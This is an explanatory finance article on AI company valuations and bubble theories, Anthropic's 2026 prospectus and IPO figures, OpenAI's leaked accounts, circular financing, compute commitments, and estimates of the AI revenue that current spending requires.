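# AI Company Valuations, Revenue and the Incentive to Publicise Research

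## How AI companies are priced and what a bubble is

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and investors price those companies mainly on what they may earn in future. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's running record of deals between AI companies, lists Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue as $17.0 billion. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not yet gone public; the same record gives its last private valuation as $852 billion.

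Nobody can yet check whether such prices are right, because the profits that would justify them lie years ahead. Some investors and economists suspect a bubble like the one in internet shares that burst in 2000. Others think the prices are a reasonable bet on a technology that keeps improving quickly. An unusual complication in this dispute is that investors learn how fast AI is improving partly from research that the companies themselves choose to publish.

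### The companies and the money between them

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, while Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so investors can't buy shares in it alone. Labs need huge amounts of computing power and rent much of it from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, known as neoclouds, also rent out computing power for AI. All of these companies buy chips, mainly from Nvidia. Software companies build products on the labs' models.

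Revenue moves up this chain from the person who pays for a chatbot to the lab, then to the cloud company, then to the chip maker. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) records $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue at Nvidia in a single quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four hyperscalers in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.

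Suppliers often invest in the AI companies that buy from them. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, and Alphabet added $10 billion that year. Anthropic buys computing from both. Baker (2026) points out in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* that a substantial part of what Anthropic pays the two companies therefore comes, directly or indirectly, from them. Nvidia also invests in its customers. Francis puts these stakes at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier.

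Critics call this circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on that company's servers. The cloud company books $1 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. Baker sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer, and the arrangement works if outside customers later pay enough to cover the server bill. Until they do, the sales are weaker evidence of demand than they look. Headline sums can also differ from what companies sign. Press reports in July 2026 put Nvidia's financing for OpenAI at $600 billion, but according to Francis, the two companies signed a guarantee of $105 billion in August.

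### From a share price to a valuation

A valuation is the total worth of a company implied by the price of its shares. Take Tarn, an invented AI lab with 90 million shares. Tarn needs cash, so it negotiates with a few investment funds, which agree to buy 10 million new shares at $50 each. Tarn receives $500 million. It now has 100 million shares, and at $50 apiece they make a valuation of $5 billion. (The same deal values Tarn at $4.5 billion before the new money arrives, so two newspapers can print different figures for one round and both be right.)

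That is a private funding round, and there is some reason to doubt the $5 billion valuation. The funds bought a tenth of the company, and the valuation assumes that the rest would sell at the same price per share. New investors also often get better terms than existing shareholders, such as first claim on the money if someone later buys the company cheaply. The valuation then stays the same until the next deal, whatever happens in between. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $730 billion the following February. OpenAI's shares had no public market in those months to show whether other buyers agreed.

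A company joins a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Anyone can then trade the shares, and the price changes throughout the day. The valuation is still the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so trades in a small fraction of the shares set the value of all of them. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its IPO, trading opened at $111.50 and the day closed at $97.17. With about 18 billion shares, the fall from open to close cut the valuation by more than $250 billion in an afternoon. One advantage of an exchange over a private round is that sceptics can usually bet against a listed company by borrowing its shares and selling them.

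### Revenue, profit and cash

Tarn's sales are $30 million in the first quarter, $60 million in the second, $90 million in the third and $120 million in the fourth, including $45 million in December. It also spends $300 million on chips that it expects to use for five years. Five different figures describe that year.

| Measure | Working, in millions of dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue: sales counted in the accounts for a period that has ended | 30 + 60 + 90 + 120 | $300 million |
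| Run-rate revenue: a recent month or quarter multiplied up to a year | 45 × 12 | $540 million |
| Operating profit: revenue less the costs of running the business | 300 − 500 (computing, research, staff) − 60 (one year's share of the chips) | $260 million loss |
| Net profit: the result after interest, tax, and gains or losses on investments | −260 − 20 (interest) + 50 (rise in value of a stake in another company) | $230 million loss |
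| Cash flow: money in less money out | 300 + 40 (customers paying early for next year) − 500 − 20 − 300 (chips) | $480 million outflow |

Run-rate revenue is a projection, and most of the sales it counts have not happened yet. A fast-growing company has a fair argument for quoting it, because revenue from a year ago is a poor guide to revenue in the coming year. The figure also depends on the period used, so multiplying Tarn's last quarter by four gives $480 million instead of $540 million. At a valuation of $5 billion, Tarn is priced at about 17 times its recognised revenue or 9 times its run-rate revenue, and news reports may use either multiple.

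The profit figures also depend on judgements. Tarn counts a fifth of the cost of its chips as an expense this year because it expects them to last five years. If they last three, the yearly expense is $100 million and the operating loss grows to $300 million, even though the business hasn't changed. The net loss is smaller than the operating loss only because a stake Tarn owns rose in value on paper. Large technology companies that own stakes in AI labs can report similar gains. None of the five figures includes compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. The company often has to pay for this capacity whether or not it uses it.

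Cash is what runs out. Tarn used up $480 million in the year, nearly everything its funding round brought in.

### Price, fundamental value and the part left over

What is a share worth, then? The usual answer in economics is its fundamental value: all the cash its owner can expect from it in future, with later cash counted for less, because money in hand now could earn a return in the meantime. (Discounted cash flow is the name for the calculation.) If investors want 10% a year, a share that will pay $5 every year for ever is worth $50, since $5 is 10% of $50. If the share trades at $60, the remaining $10 is the bubble component:

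price = fundamental value + bubble component

People will pay the extra $10 only if they expect to sell to someone else for more. A bubble, on this definition, is a price above what expected future cash can justify, sustained by the hope of resale. In *What are Asset Price Bubbles?*, Baumann and Janischewski (2025) reviewed 110 papers that define a bubble and found that 92 compare the price with some version of fundamental value. Other definitions use only the path of the price, such as a steep rise followed by a crash. These are easier to apply, but a share price can also rise and crash because the company's prospects improved and then got worse. A definition that requires a crash also cannot identify a bubble before the crash.

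The trouble with the fundamental-value definition is that nobody can observe the bubble component. The price is on a screen. Fundamental value depends on decades of cash that has not arrived, so an analyst has to estimate it and subtract, and every mistake in the estimate turns up in the answer disguised as bubble:

estimated bubble = true bubble + (true fundamental value − estimated fundamental value)

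An analyst who expects the $60 share to pay $5 a year finds a $10 bubble. A colleague who expects $6 a year finds none. A third analyst also expects $5 but thinks investors accept an 8.3% return, which makes the share worth $60. Nobody can tell from the share price data which of them is right, so any test for a bubble also tests the analyst's assumptions about cash and returns. Gürkaynak (2005) surveyed the statistical literature in *Econometric Tests of Asset Price Bubbles* and found that for almost every paper that detects a bubble, another relaxes some assumption about fundamentals and fits the same data equally well without one. Researchers can wait and add up what a share actually paid, but Baumann and Janischewski estimate that this takes about 30 years.

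Using present earnings doesn't solve the problem. John Higgins, chief markets economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, told Rogelberg in March 2026 that technology shares had become cheaper relative to earnings since about October 2025, so by that measure the bubble had already burst. But he worried that "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves." A normal price-to-earnings ratio is less reassuring if chip makers' record profits come from customers who are spending investors' money. Wang and Chen also give a reason not to judge "AI" as a whole, since prices may be justified in only some layers of the industry. They concluded in May 2026 that real revenue substantially supported the valuations of the largest listed chip and cloud companies, and saw more bubble-like pricing among private labs, thin-profit application companies and speculative data-centre projects.

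### How prices could come loose from value

Economists disagree about why anyone would pay $60 for $50 of expected cash. In the **rational** account, buyers know they are overpaying but still earn their required return as long as the bubble component grows at that rate. If the required return is 10%, a buyer who pays $60 collects $5 and sees the $10 bubble grow to $11, which together make a 10% return. If the bubble has a one-in-five chance of vanishing within the year, it must reach $13.75 if it survives, so a riskier bubble has to grow faster. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from Australia's central bank, describes investors who rationally hold a bubble even though they are certain it will eventually collapse. However, *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (2023) notes that it is fundamentally difficult to generate such a bubble in a model when the asset pays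 dividends.

The **behavioural** account drops the assumption that all investors are so calculating. *Extrapolation and Bubbles* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2016) presents a model in which many investors buy mostly because the price has been rising, and give only about a tenth of their attention to whether the asset is too expensive. A run of good news lifts the price, the rise attracts these buyers, and the cautious investors sell all their holdings. When the good news slackens, the rise slows, enthusiasm fades and the price falls back. The model shows how a bubble could work, but Barberis and colleagues say it does not settle whether real markets have bubbles of this kind. The good news in the model is true, which matters for AI because it means that real progress can start a bubble.

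The **credit-driven** account of bubbles, which Wang and Chen trace to the economists Charles Kindleberger and Hyman Minsky, centres on borrowing. A new technology attracts lenders, their loans push up asset prices, and the higher-priced assets serve as collateral for more loans, until some borrowers cannot pay. This account now looks relevant to parts of the AI industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a count by the news site The Information of up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments from Nvidia to support new data centres, including promises to pay landlords if tenants default. In the same week of October 2026, shares in CoreWeave and two other neoclouds fell by 15 to 20%. Roach (2026), in *Meet Your Overlords*, reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed the rapid growth of AI debt and circular financing in a speech that November on risks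 to the financial system.

### Useful, profitable, and profitable for whom

People arguing about an AI bubble often conflate three claims: that AI is useful, that AI will earn large profits, and that today's shareholders will receive those profits.

There is good evidence that AI is useful. Wang and Chen cite experiments in which ChatGPT shortened professional writing tasks and improved the results, and a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff more productive. But a useful product may not be very profitable. If several labs sell similar models, or if free models are nearly as good, competition pushes prices down towards cost and most of the benefit goes to customers. Railways, for example, were very useful to the public even when their investors had paid too much.

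Even large profits from AI may go to the chip maker or the owner of the data centre, or be divided among more shares. Suppose Tarn one day pays out $500 million a year. With 100 million shares, each receives $5 a year, and the $50 price was fair. If Tarn had to sell another 100 million shares to get there, each receives $2.50 and was worth about $25. Investors who paid $50 would then have paid about twice what a share was worth, even though they were right about AI.

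### Why a company might care how its research looks

Tarn will soon need another $500 million. At $50 a share, it must issue 10 million new shares, and its existing owners keep about 91% of the company. At $25, it must issue 20 million, and they keep about 83%. Investors cannot see Tarn's fundamental value, so they look for signs of it, such as whether other investors have put money in. Baker describes Amazon's and Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic as a vote of confidence that made others more willing to follow. A striking research result could have the same effect, since it bears directly on how capable the company's future products will be.

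Whether AI companies are worth their prices is a separate question from whether dependence on investors shapes what AI labs announce, when they announce it and what they leave out. Without lying, a company can give a true result a bigger launch than it deserves, time it for the month before a share sale, or leave a disappointing experiment unpublished. But labs also publicise research to hire scientists, win customers, earn scientific credit or warn the public, and investors who feel misled can sue, so the incentive to please investors is by itself poor evidence about any particular announcement. A company's mathematical proof can be correct and its announcement well timed for a funding round while its shares are overpriced, so each of these claims needs its own evidence.

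## What company accounts show

Until October 2026, outsiders had to piece together the finances of AI labs from leaks, press releases and the accounts of their suppliers. Anthropic had announced that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. On 26 October, Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1), which a US company must file before it sells shares to the public, and it amended the prospectus three times over the next month. Recognised revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to the prospectus, about half the year-end run rate, because sales grew quickly during the year.

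### Anthropic's revenue and operating result

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.956 billion. Some articles give $16.8 billion, which Parekh traces to a preview that Anthropic gave investors before it had filed the quarter's accounts. The 2026 accounts are unaudited, as accounts for part of a year usually are.

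| Quarter | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue in 2026 | Operating result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.38 billion | $4.73 billion | $1.67 billion loss |
| Second | $0.79 billion | $11.56 billion | $0.97 billion profit |
| Third | $1.38 billion | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion loss |

Much of the improvement up to the summer came from computing costs growing more slowly than sales. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

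Costs exceeded sales again in the third quarter, as revenue rose by $5.4 billion and operating costs by $6.9 billion. Anthropic, quoted by Rijo, gave two main reasons. It had used $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its multi-year ones, and it had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The expensive computing is harder to exclude, since Anthropic needed it to serve customers.

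Companies often publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out costs they consider untypical. Anthropic's adjusted profit for the first half was $1.62 billion, excluding non-cash charitable contributions and staff pay in shares. Under standard accounting rules, it made an operating loss of $693 million. Paying staff in shares is a real cost to the other shareholders because it reduces their portion of the company.

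### How a small operating loss became an $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, five times its revenue. Nearly all of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

Suppose Tarn, the invented lab from the previous section, borrows $100 million and gives the lender the right to take 2 million shares instead of repayment. If Tarn's share price then rises from $50 to $150, the value of those shares rises from $100 million to $300 million. If Tarn carries the debt at its current market value, it must now show a debt of about $300 million and record the extra $200 million as a loss, even though it has paid nobody anything. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts.

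So a lab with many convertible notes reports larger losses the more investors think it is worth. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in the first half of 2026, and the steps from revenue to net loss, which combine figures from Parekh and from Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, look like this:

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Operating expenses, including 8.95 for computing | −17.0 |
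| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −72.4 |
| Similar charges on agreements to sell notes | −8.8 |
| Everything else (the balancing figure) | +1.2 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

Over the same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. Without the two revaluation charges, which took no money out of the company, the loss would have been a gain of about $0.4 billion. Adding back the staff shares and charitable contributions, about $2.3 billion more, brings the gain to $2.7 billion. Most of the remaining $1.2 billion probably reflects timing, since Anthropic attributed part of the improvement in its cash flow to when customers paid and when it paid suppliers. Cash gained through timing can flow out again in a later quarter.

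Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the notes as in effect already converted and puts the word "loss" in quotation marks. That is fair as a comment on the business, because the charge has nothing to do with whether Anthropic makes money from selling Claude. But the charge does record a real transfer of value from the other shareholders to the noteholders, who received shares worth far more than they had lent.

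The same rise in Anthropic's valuation also increased Amazon's profit. Amazon, which held Anthropic's notes and then preferred shares, reported a $12.3 billion increase in the value of its private investments in the first quarter of 2026, mainly from Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors describe the two companies' entries as mirror images. Neither company received or paid any cash in the revaluation.

### The share sale of November 2026

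On 17 November Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later it raised the offer to 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on 19 November, when US share indexes fell to seven-month lows. The shares still closed about 17% above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

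News reports give different figures for how much the sale raised because it had several parts. The 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, the figure in most first-day reports. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). Altogether, buyers paid $119.5 billion. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who were selling, and Anthropic received the rest, before fees.

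Valuations differ mainly because reporters multiplied the number of shares by different prices. The offer price implies about $1.5 trillion, the opening price about $2 trillion, and the closing price $1.75 trillion. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) used the opening price. Share counts can also differ, depending on whether they include shares that employees have a right to but do not yet own. Articles from before the sale could only report investors' expectations, which ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

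Anthropic's last private funding round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion. Its valuation at the first close was about 80% higher, and roughly $118 billion of that increase was new cash.

### Why the totals for compute commitments disagree

Anthropic owns few of the machines it runs on. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its compute commitments are much larger.

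Journalists published at least six totals for these commitments in six weeks. The lowest, $518 billion, comes from a Reuters story of 29 September about a leaked draft of the prospectus, which KSL ran as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. That total covers six partners: $161.2 billion of equipment leases involving Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and more than $20 billion for AMD.

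The prospectus Anthropic published in October described many individual contracts but left the total blank, as Rijo noted in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). Reporters and analysts therefore calculated their own totals. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) added up two groups of contracts, sorted by starting date. Tully counted seven agreements, while Parekh added up the amounts for each partner. Anthropic supplied the total on 2 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports a slightly higher one from the amendment of 10 November.

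| Date in 2026 | Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | $518 billion | KSL | Six named partners in a leaked draft |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150 billion starting in 2028–31 |
| 27 October | $630 billion | Tully | Seven service agreements and equipment leases |
| 28 October | About $800 billion | Parekh | The amounts beside each partner in the published prospectus |
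| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases, including those it signed after 30 September |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | Anthropic's updated total |

About $60 billion of the increase from $518 billion to $895.4 billion is new business. Between the September draft and the November amendment, Google's contract grew to $121.3 billion, Microsoft's to $44.9 billion, and the deals with Musk's companies to as much as $120.5 billion. The rest of the increase comes from Anthropic's wider count, which includes all its purchase commitments and leases. The November totals are the better ones to use because they come from Anthropic and have a stated scope. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the remainder between 2031 and 2045.

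According to the Reuters story, about 80% of $518 billion, or some $414 billion, was fixed, meaning Anthropic could not escape it if its sales disappointed. Tully put the fixed part at 70% of $630 billion, or $441 billion. The dollar amounts are close, which suggests that the two counts differ mainly in how many cancellable contracts they include. If Tully's contracts are all part of the latest total, at least about half of the $900.9 billion is fixed.

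Anthropic's cloud contracts are "fixed" in that they set a minimum spend. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," Anthropic wrote in the leaked draft, and its agreement with Amazon has similar terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the combined minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion after the November amendment. Anthropic pays this only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so a late data centre delays payment. The xAI deals in the September draft were much less binding, and Anthropic could cancel most of them with 90 days' notice.

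Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Its computing costs in the second quarter were $5.6 billion, or about $22 billion a year, so its yearly bill could roughly triple. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by Parekh's figures (Tully gives $122 billion), and the share sale added nearly $118 billion. Anthropic can therefore pay its bills for the next year or two even if it has a bad year, but it will need future revenue to meet its commitments for the late 2020s.

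### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers much more than its customers have committed to pay Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid for what they used and could use less the following month. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, treats this mismatch as the main risk in the prospectus, because if demand fell, revenue would drop quickly while Anthropic would still owe most of its computing bill.

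Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers. These three companies rent computers to Anthropic, own shares in it, sell its models and compete with it with their own models. Anthropic told investors that the three might put their own computing needs first.

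Still, Anthropic has many large customers beyond the top five. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year before were now spending around nine times as much in total, even after counting those who had left. This growth is strong evidence that businesses found the models useful enough to buy more, but past spending doesn't oblige them to keep buying. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules.

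### OpenAI's accounts, as far as anyone outside has seen them

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. Parekh reports that it filed a draft confidentially, and it plans to list its shares in 2027. The best figures are for 2025 and come from leaked audited accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified in June 2026. Cape Fear Advisors, who summarise the accounts, label the figures "reported, not filed."

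| | OpenAI, 2025 (leaked) | Anthropic, 2025 (filed) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Net loss | $60.4 billion | $42.0 billion |

OpenAI's operating loss was $20.92 billion on costs of $34 billion. Its net loss was about $40 billion larger because, as at Anthropic, convertible and preferred instruments rose in value. About half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and one of its investors.

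OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's in 2025, but Anthropic took in more in the first half of 2026 than OpenAI had in all of 2025. Comparisons of their revenue also depend on whether each company counts sales through cloud companies gross or net. If a customer pays $100 for a lab's model through a cloud company that keeps $20, the lab reports $100 of revenue and a $20 cost under gross counting, or $80 of revenue under net counting. The profit is the same either way, but gross revenue is a quarter higher. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the choice could noticeably change a ranking by revenue, though it couldn't explain Anthropic's growth.

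Outsiders can use Anthropic's prospectus to compare its coming bills with its cash and revenue, but they can't do the same for OpenAI in 2026. A loss-making company must cover the shortfall with money from investors or lenders, and the size of OpenAI's shortfall depends on commitments it has not disclosed in a public filing. Announced totals are a poor substitute. For example, OpenAI expects to share the costs of the planned $500 billion Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, so it would be wrong to count the full amount as OpenAI's debt.

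### The spending and debt behind the labs

The labs can grow with so little capital spending because other companies buy the buildings and chips. In the third quarter of 2026, the four hyperscalers' capital spending was more than $210 billion, over 12 times Anthropic's revenue, although they also build for their own products and many other customers.

This spending reduces cash immediately but profit only gradually. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, less its capital spending, so the whole $210 billion is subtracted in the quarter it is spent. Profit falls by only about $9 billion a quarter, because the cost is spread over an average life of six years. A hyperscaler that builds quickly can therefore report record profits while its free cash flow shrinks, and may have to borrow. Each quarter's spending also adds a new charge to those already running, so after two years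 of building at that pace, the charges would total around $280 billion a year, whether or not customers were renting the machines.

Some of the borrowing is hard to find in any one company's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors describe a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. It owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, much of the loss could fall on Broadcom's shareholders. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about the financing, but its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refers only to "a customer."

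### What circular financing does to reported revenue

The chip maker AMD is investing in its own customer, Anthropic. According to the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, AMD committed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply computing capacity worth more than $20 billion. AMD was also one of the seven buyers in the private sale in November.

AMD accounts for the share purchase and the computing sale as two separate transactions. It records no expense when it buys the shares, and when it delivers $20 billion of computing it records $20 billion of revenue, just as it would for an unconnected customer. Up to $5 billion of that revenue could be AMD's own cash coming back, leaving as little as $15 billion from anyone else. This follows accounting rules, and AMD does own shares in return for its $5 billion, though their value could rise or fall.

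Circular financing matters most when a lab can't pay its suppliers out of its own sales. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue covered only about 38% of its costs, so the rest had to come from investors, lenders or savings. About 9% of that revenue was also circular, because it came from Microsoft and SoftBank, two of its shareholders. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 covered about 97% of its operating costs. Suppliers provided $26.0 billion (22%) of the $119.5 billion in its November share sale, but Anthropic could have paid its current bills without them. On these figures, circular financing is a good reason to discount chip and cloud companies' sales to OpenAI in 2025, but a weaker reason to discount their sales to Anthropic in late 2026. The case is stronger for Anthropic's future contracts, which are far larger than its present revenue.

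### Future demand

Whether Anthropic can meet its commitments depends mostly on how much customers buy after 30 September 2026, when its accounts end. Its revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion over the next year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion it owes under its commitments in that time, even before paying any staff. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would take in about $194 billion over the same year.

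The accounts also don't show why growth slowed. Mowshowitz blames a period in which Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's, mentions that customers may use the models less in the summer, and expects growth to pick up again. A third possibility is that the customers who needed the models most had already bought them. All three explanations are consistent with a 47% rise, but they imply different growth rates in 2027. Anthropic told investors that it did not expect comparable growth to continue and could not promise any growth. Companies routinely include such warnings in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that Anthropic's managers expected trouble.

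Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same uncertainty in December 2025. The company has to arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will produce. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short. Anthropic therefore expects to do worse than that scenario about one time in ten. The protection also depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, which a company with three years of meaningful sales has had little chance to test.

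## How much revenue current prices require

Anthropic could pay all its bills and still disappoint its shareholders. Some bought in the IPO, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and the return they want determines roughly how much Anthropic must one day earn.

### Discounted cash flow, run backwards

For a five-year forecast, the standard discounted cash flow formula, as Wang and Chen give it, is:

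value today = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + C₅/(1 + r)⁵ + TV/(1 + r)⁵

C₁ to C₅ are the free cash flows in years one to five, and r is the yearly return investors require. TV is the terminal value, which is the company's value at the end of year five based on what it will earn afterwards. Analysts usually forecast the cash flows and solve for the value. For a company as young as Anthropic, that forecast is mostly guesswork, so it is more informative to start from the price and solve for the profit that would justify it.

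Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and investors require 10% a year. It pays out nothing for five years and issues no new shares, and at the end investors will pay 25 times its yearly profit. The first five terms of the formula are then zero, and the rest takes three steps:

1. The company must be worth 1.5 × 1.1⁵ = $2.42 trillion in year five.
2. At 25 times profit, it must then earn $96.6 billion a year.
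3. If it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as net profit, it needs revenue of $387 billion.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied up to a year, is about $68 billion. It would have to grow by about 42% a year for five years. Other profit margins give quite different answers:

| Net margin | Revenue needed in year five | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $644 billion | 57% |
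| 25% | $387 billion | 42% |
| 35% | $276 billion | 32% |

The required return matters much less. At the 25% margin, a return of 8% lowers the required revenue to $353 billion, and 12% raises it to $423 billion. The multiple of 25 affects the result as much as the margin does, since halving either one doubles the required revenue. That multiple is also fairly generous, because at a 10% required return, a company that pays out all its profit is worth 25 times that profit only if the profit grows by 6% a year forever.

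The margin is the assumption that matters most, because there is little evidence about it and it also affects the multiple. Anthropic's best quarter so far had an operating margin of 8% before tax, and the company made a loss in the next quarter. If competition held the margin to 15%, investors would probably also pay less than 25 times profit. At 15 times profit, the company would need $1.07 trillion of revenue, which means growth of 74% a year over five years. Investors willing to wait ten years instead of five could accept slower growth. With a 25% margin and a multiple of 25, revenue would then have to grow by about 25% a year, to $623 billion.

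### What the whole build-out needs

Hyperscalers, landlords and lenders have also put money into AI, mostly into data centres, and several economists have estimated how much revenue would repay it.

*AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) applies a discounted cash flow model to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It estimates that these six companies have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in AI revenue. Forecasts and company plans imply another $5.7 trillion of spending from 2026 to 2030. To break even on that spending, after giving lenders and shareholders the return they require, the six would need $13.1 trillion of AI revenue over ten years. To do as well as they do in their existing businesses, they would need $18.7 trillion. The $13.1 trillion is roughly the total revenue of all their businesses over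 the past ten years.

Based on past spending alone, the six companies would need $520–850 billion in AI revenue in the next year, about three to four and a half times this year's total. Bernstein and Cummings call for such a jump only once, but *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports it as tripling or quadrupling every year for a decade, which would multiply revenue at least 59,000 times. Peck does identify a weakness in their analysis, which assumes that the cost of capital stays about the same even though interest rates are rising.

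Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a data-centre campus that draws 200 megawatts at about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. In the October version of Van Nieuwerburgh's model, summarised in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), US investment comes to nearly $9 trillion from 2025 to 2032. Once the new capacity is fully running, it must bring in $3.55 trillion a year to earn a 10% return before any borrowing. This assumes that half of the revenue is left after running costs. If only a third is left, the requirement rises to $5.38 trillion.

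The consultancy Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, according to Cooter (2026) in *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments*. Using the rule of thumb that capital spending should be about a quarter of revenue, Bain calculates that this would require $6 trillion in annual revenue. It thinks existing consumer and business markets for AI could supply at most $1.8 trillion of this.

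Callum Williams of *The Economist*, who had published an analysis of the same problem in July, then compared the available estimates. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that these estimates, including its own, are close together, at $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030.

| Estimate | AI revenue needed | Required return | Life of chips | What counts as AI revenue |
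|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years | Cost of capital (low figure) or return on existing businesses (high figure) | 5–6 years | Additional AI sales of six companies, including sales to labs they partly own |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October version | $3.55 trillion a year | 10% | 6 years | Revenue from new US data-centre capacity |
| Bain, 2026 | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | None; capital spending is 25% of revenue | None | The whole AI market |
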